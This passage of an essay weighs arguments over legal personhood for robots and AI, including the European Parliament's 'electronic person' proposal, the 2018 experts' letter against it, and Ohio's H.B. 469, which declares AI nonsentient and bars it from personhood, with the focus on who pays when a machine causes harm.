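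But members also described a robot's autonomy as "purely technological", and their proposal doesn't require a robot to have a mind. Their main argument was that when a robot makes its own decisions, an accident may be hard to trace to a human being, so the usual rules may not identify anyone who has to compensate the victim. Companies are already legal persons, though nobody thinks they feel pain. An electronic person would similarly be a legal device for compensating victims.

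It isn't clear that anyone needs robots to be legal persons. If a care robot breaks a man's hip, an insurer or a fund can compensate him without the robot being a person. Even if the robot were a person, the money would still have to come from an insurer or a fund, because the robot has none of its own. The European Parliament said that for now a human being, and not a robot, must be responsible. It suggested that the longer someone has trained a robot, the more responsibility the trainer should bear.

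### The experts' letter

Nevejans (2018) wrote an open letter to the Commission to fight what she called a "drift" towards legal personality for robots. TechSPARK's *Bristol AI experts say rights for robots could be dangerous for humanity* (2018) dates the letter 5 April 2018 and counts 156 signatories. By 8 June there were 257, according to the RENFORCE Blog (2018) at Utrecht University. The signatories called the plan "nonsensical and non-pragmatic", as Cuddy (2018), in *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU*, reported. They made several arguments:

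- Parliament overestimated what robots can do. The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction* quotes their charge that it had "a superficial understanding" of how robots learn and how unpredictable they are.
- If robots were legal persons in the way that human beings are, they might also have rights, which would conflict with the European Convention on Human Rights.
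- Robots can't be legal persons in the way that companies are, because a company has human beings behind it who represent and direct it. UP' Magazine quotes this argument.
- Manufacturers would escape responsibility, as MIT Technology Review's *Europeans are arguing over whether robots should have rights* (2018) reports.

The complaint about overestimating robots depends on what robots can do, so it could weaken as they improve. The argument about human rights depends partly on what robots are, since the Convention protects human beings. But that argument applies only to proposals to give robots the rights of a human being, whereas Parliament had asked the Commission to consider making robots pay for damage.

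The comparison with companies is also weaker than it looks. Parliament wanted the public register to show who had contributed to a robot's fund, so human beings would have supplied the robot's money, even if they did not make its decisions.

The argument about manufacturers is the best of the four, and it would still apply if robots had minds. A company could give its robot a small fund, call it a person and refuse to pay any more. But another option on Parliament's list would have limited the liability of manufacturers, programmers, owners and users who paid into a fund, whether or not the robot was a person. Someone who wants to protect victims should look at that option just as carefully.

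### American laws against AI personhood

In the United States, some legislators have tried to rule out AI personhood in advance. 王 cites a June 2026 count by *The Regulatory Review*, a University of Pennsylvania publication, which found that at least nine states had proposed or passed laws denying legal personality to AI. One proposal is the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* (2025), which Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced on 23 September 2025, according to FastDemocracy's *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood* (2025). The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* still listed it as in committee in April 2026.

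The bill covers robots as well as software, and would bar AI systems from owning property, running companies or marrying. Most of its rules on harm are about who should pay. The owner or user would be responsible for harm that a system causes, and a developer or manufacturer could be liable for a defect. A company couldn't reduce its liability just by calling its system "aligned" or "ethically trained". These liability rules would make as much sense if robots had feelings, since dogs have feelings and their owners still pay when they bite someone.

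Other parts of the bill are about what machines are. They would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes" under Ohio law and bar anyone from considering them conscious or self-aware. Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban marrying AI systems granting legal personhood* reports that Claggett wants to keep humans in control and draw a clear line between a person and a program.

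He doesn't need the declaration for that. Dogs are sentient but aren't legal persons, so a state can refuse personhood to a machine without taking any view of its mind. Many ordinary people seem to see the difference. *Should Robots Have Standing?* (Gerdes, Coeckelbergh and Gunkel, 2022) describes a survey by Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter in which only about a third of American adults were likely to support giving a sentient AI personhood and legal standing.

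The declaration could also do harm. It is probably true of every robot sold today, but passing a law can't make it true of future robots. If scientists later found good evidence that some robot suffered, Ohio's courts would still have to treat it as though it felt nothing until the legislature changed the law. The ban on liability for machines doesn't have this drawback, because it doesn't depend on a scientific claim that might be false.

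王 thinks that policymakers' real argument has always been about who pays when something goes wrong, not whether robots are conscious. This is largely true of the European proposal, but the Ohio bill is partly an exception. Refusing personhood to machines also doesn't guarantee that anyone will pay. A bill proposed in Illinois in February 2026, which 王 also describes, would protect developers of the most advanced AI models from civil damages even if a model killed or injured a hundred people, as long as the developers had published a safety protocol beforehand and hadn't acted intentionally or recklessly.

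The legal scholars Andrea Bertolini and Francesca Episcopo, whose argument Gerdes and colleagues summarise, want lawyers to separate legal status from ontology. They would ask, for each use of a robot, whether giving it a legal status would serve a practical purpose. This is a sensible way to decide who pays when a robot injures someone, but it wouldn't work for every law about robots. A legislature could forbid people to smash a robot seal because it belongs to the ward, or because a resident loves it, without deciding what the seal is. But to forbid it for the seal's own sake, legislators would need some reason to think that the seal can be wronged.
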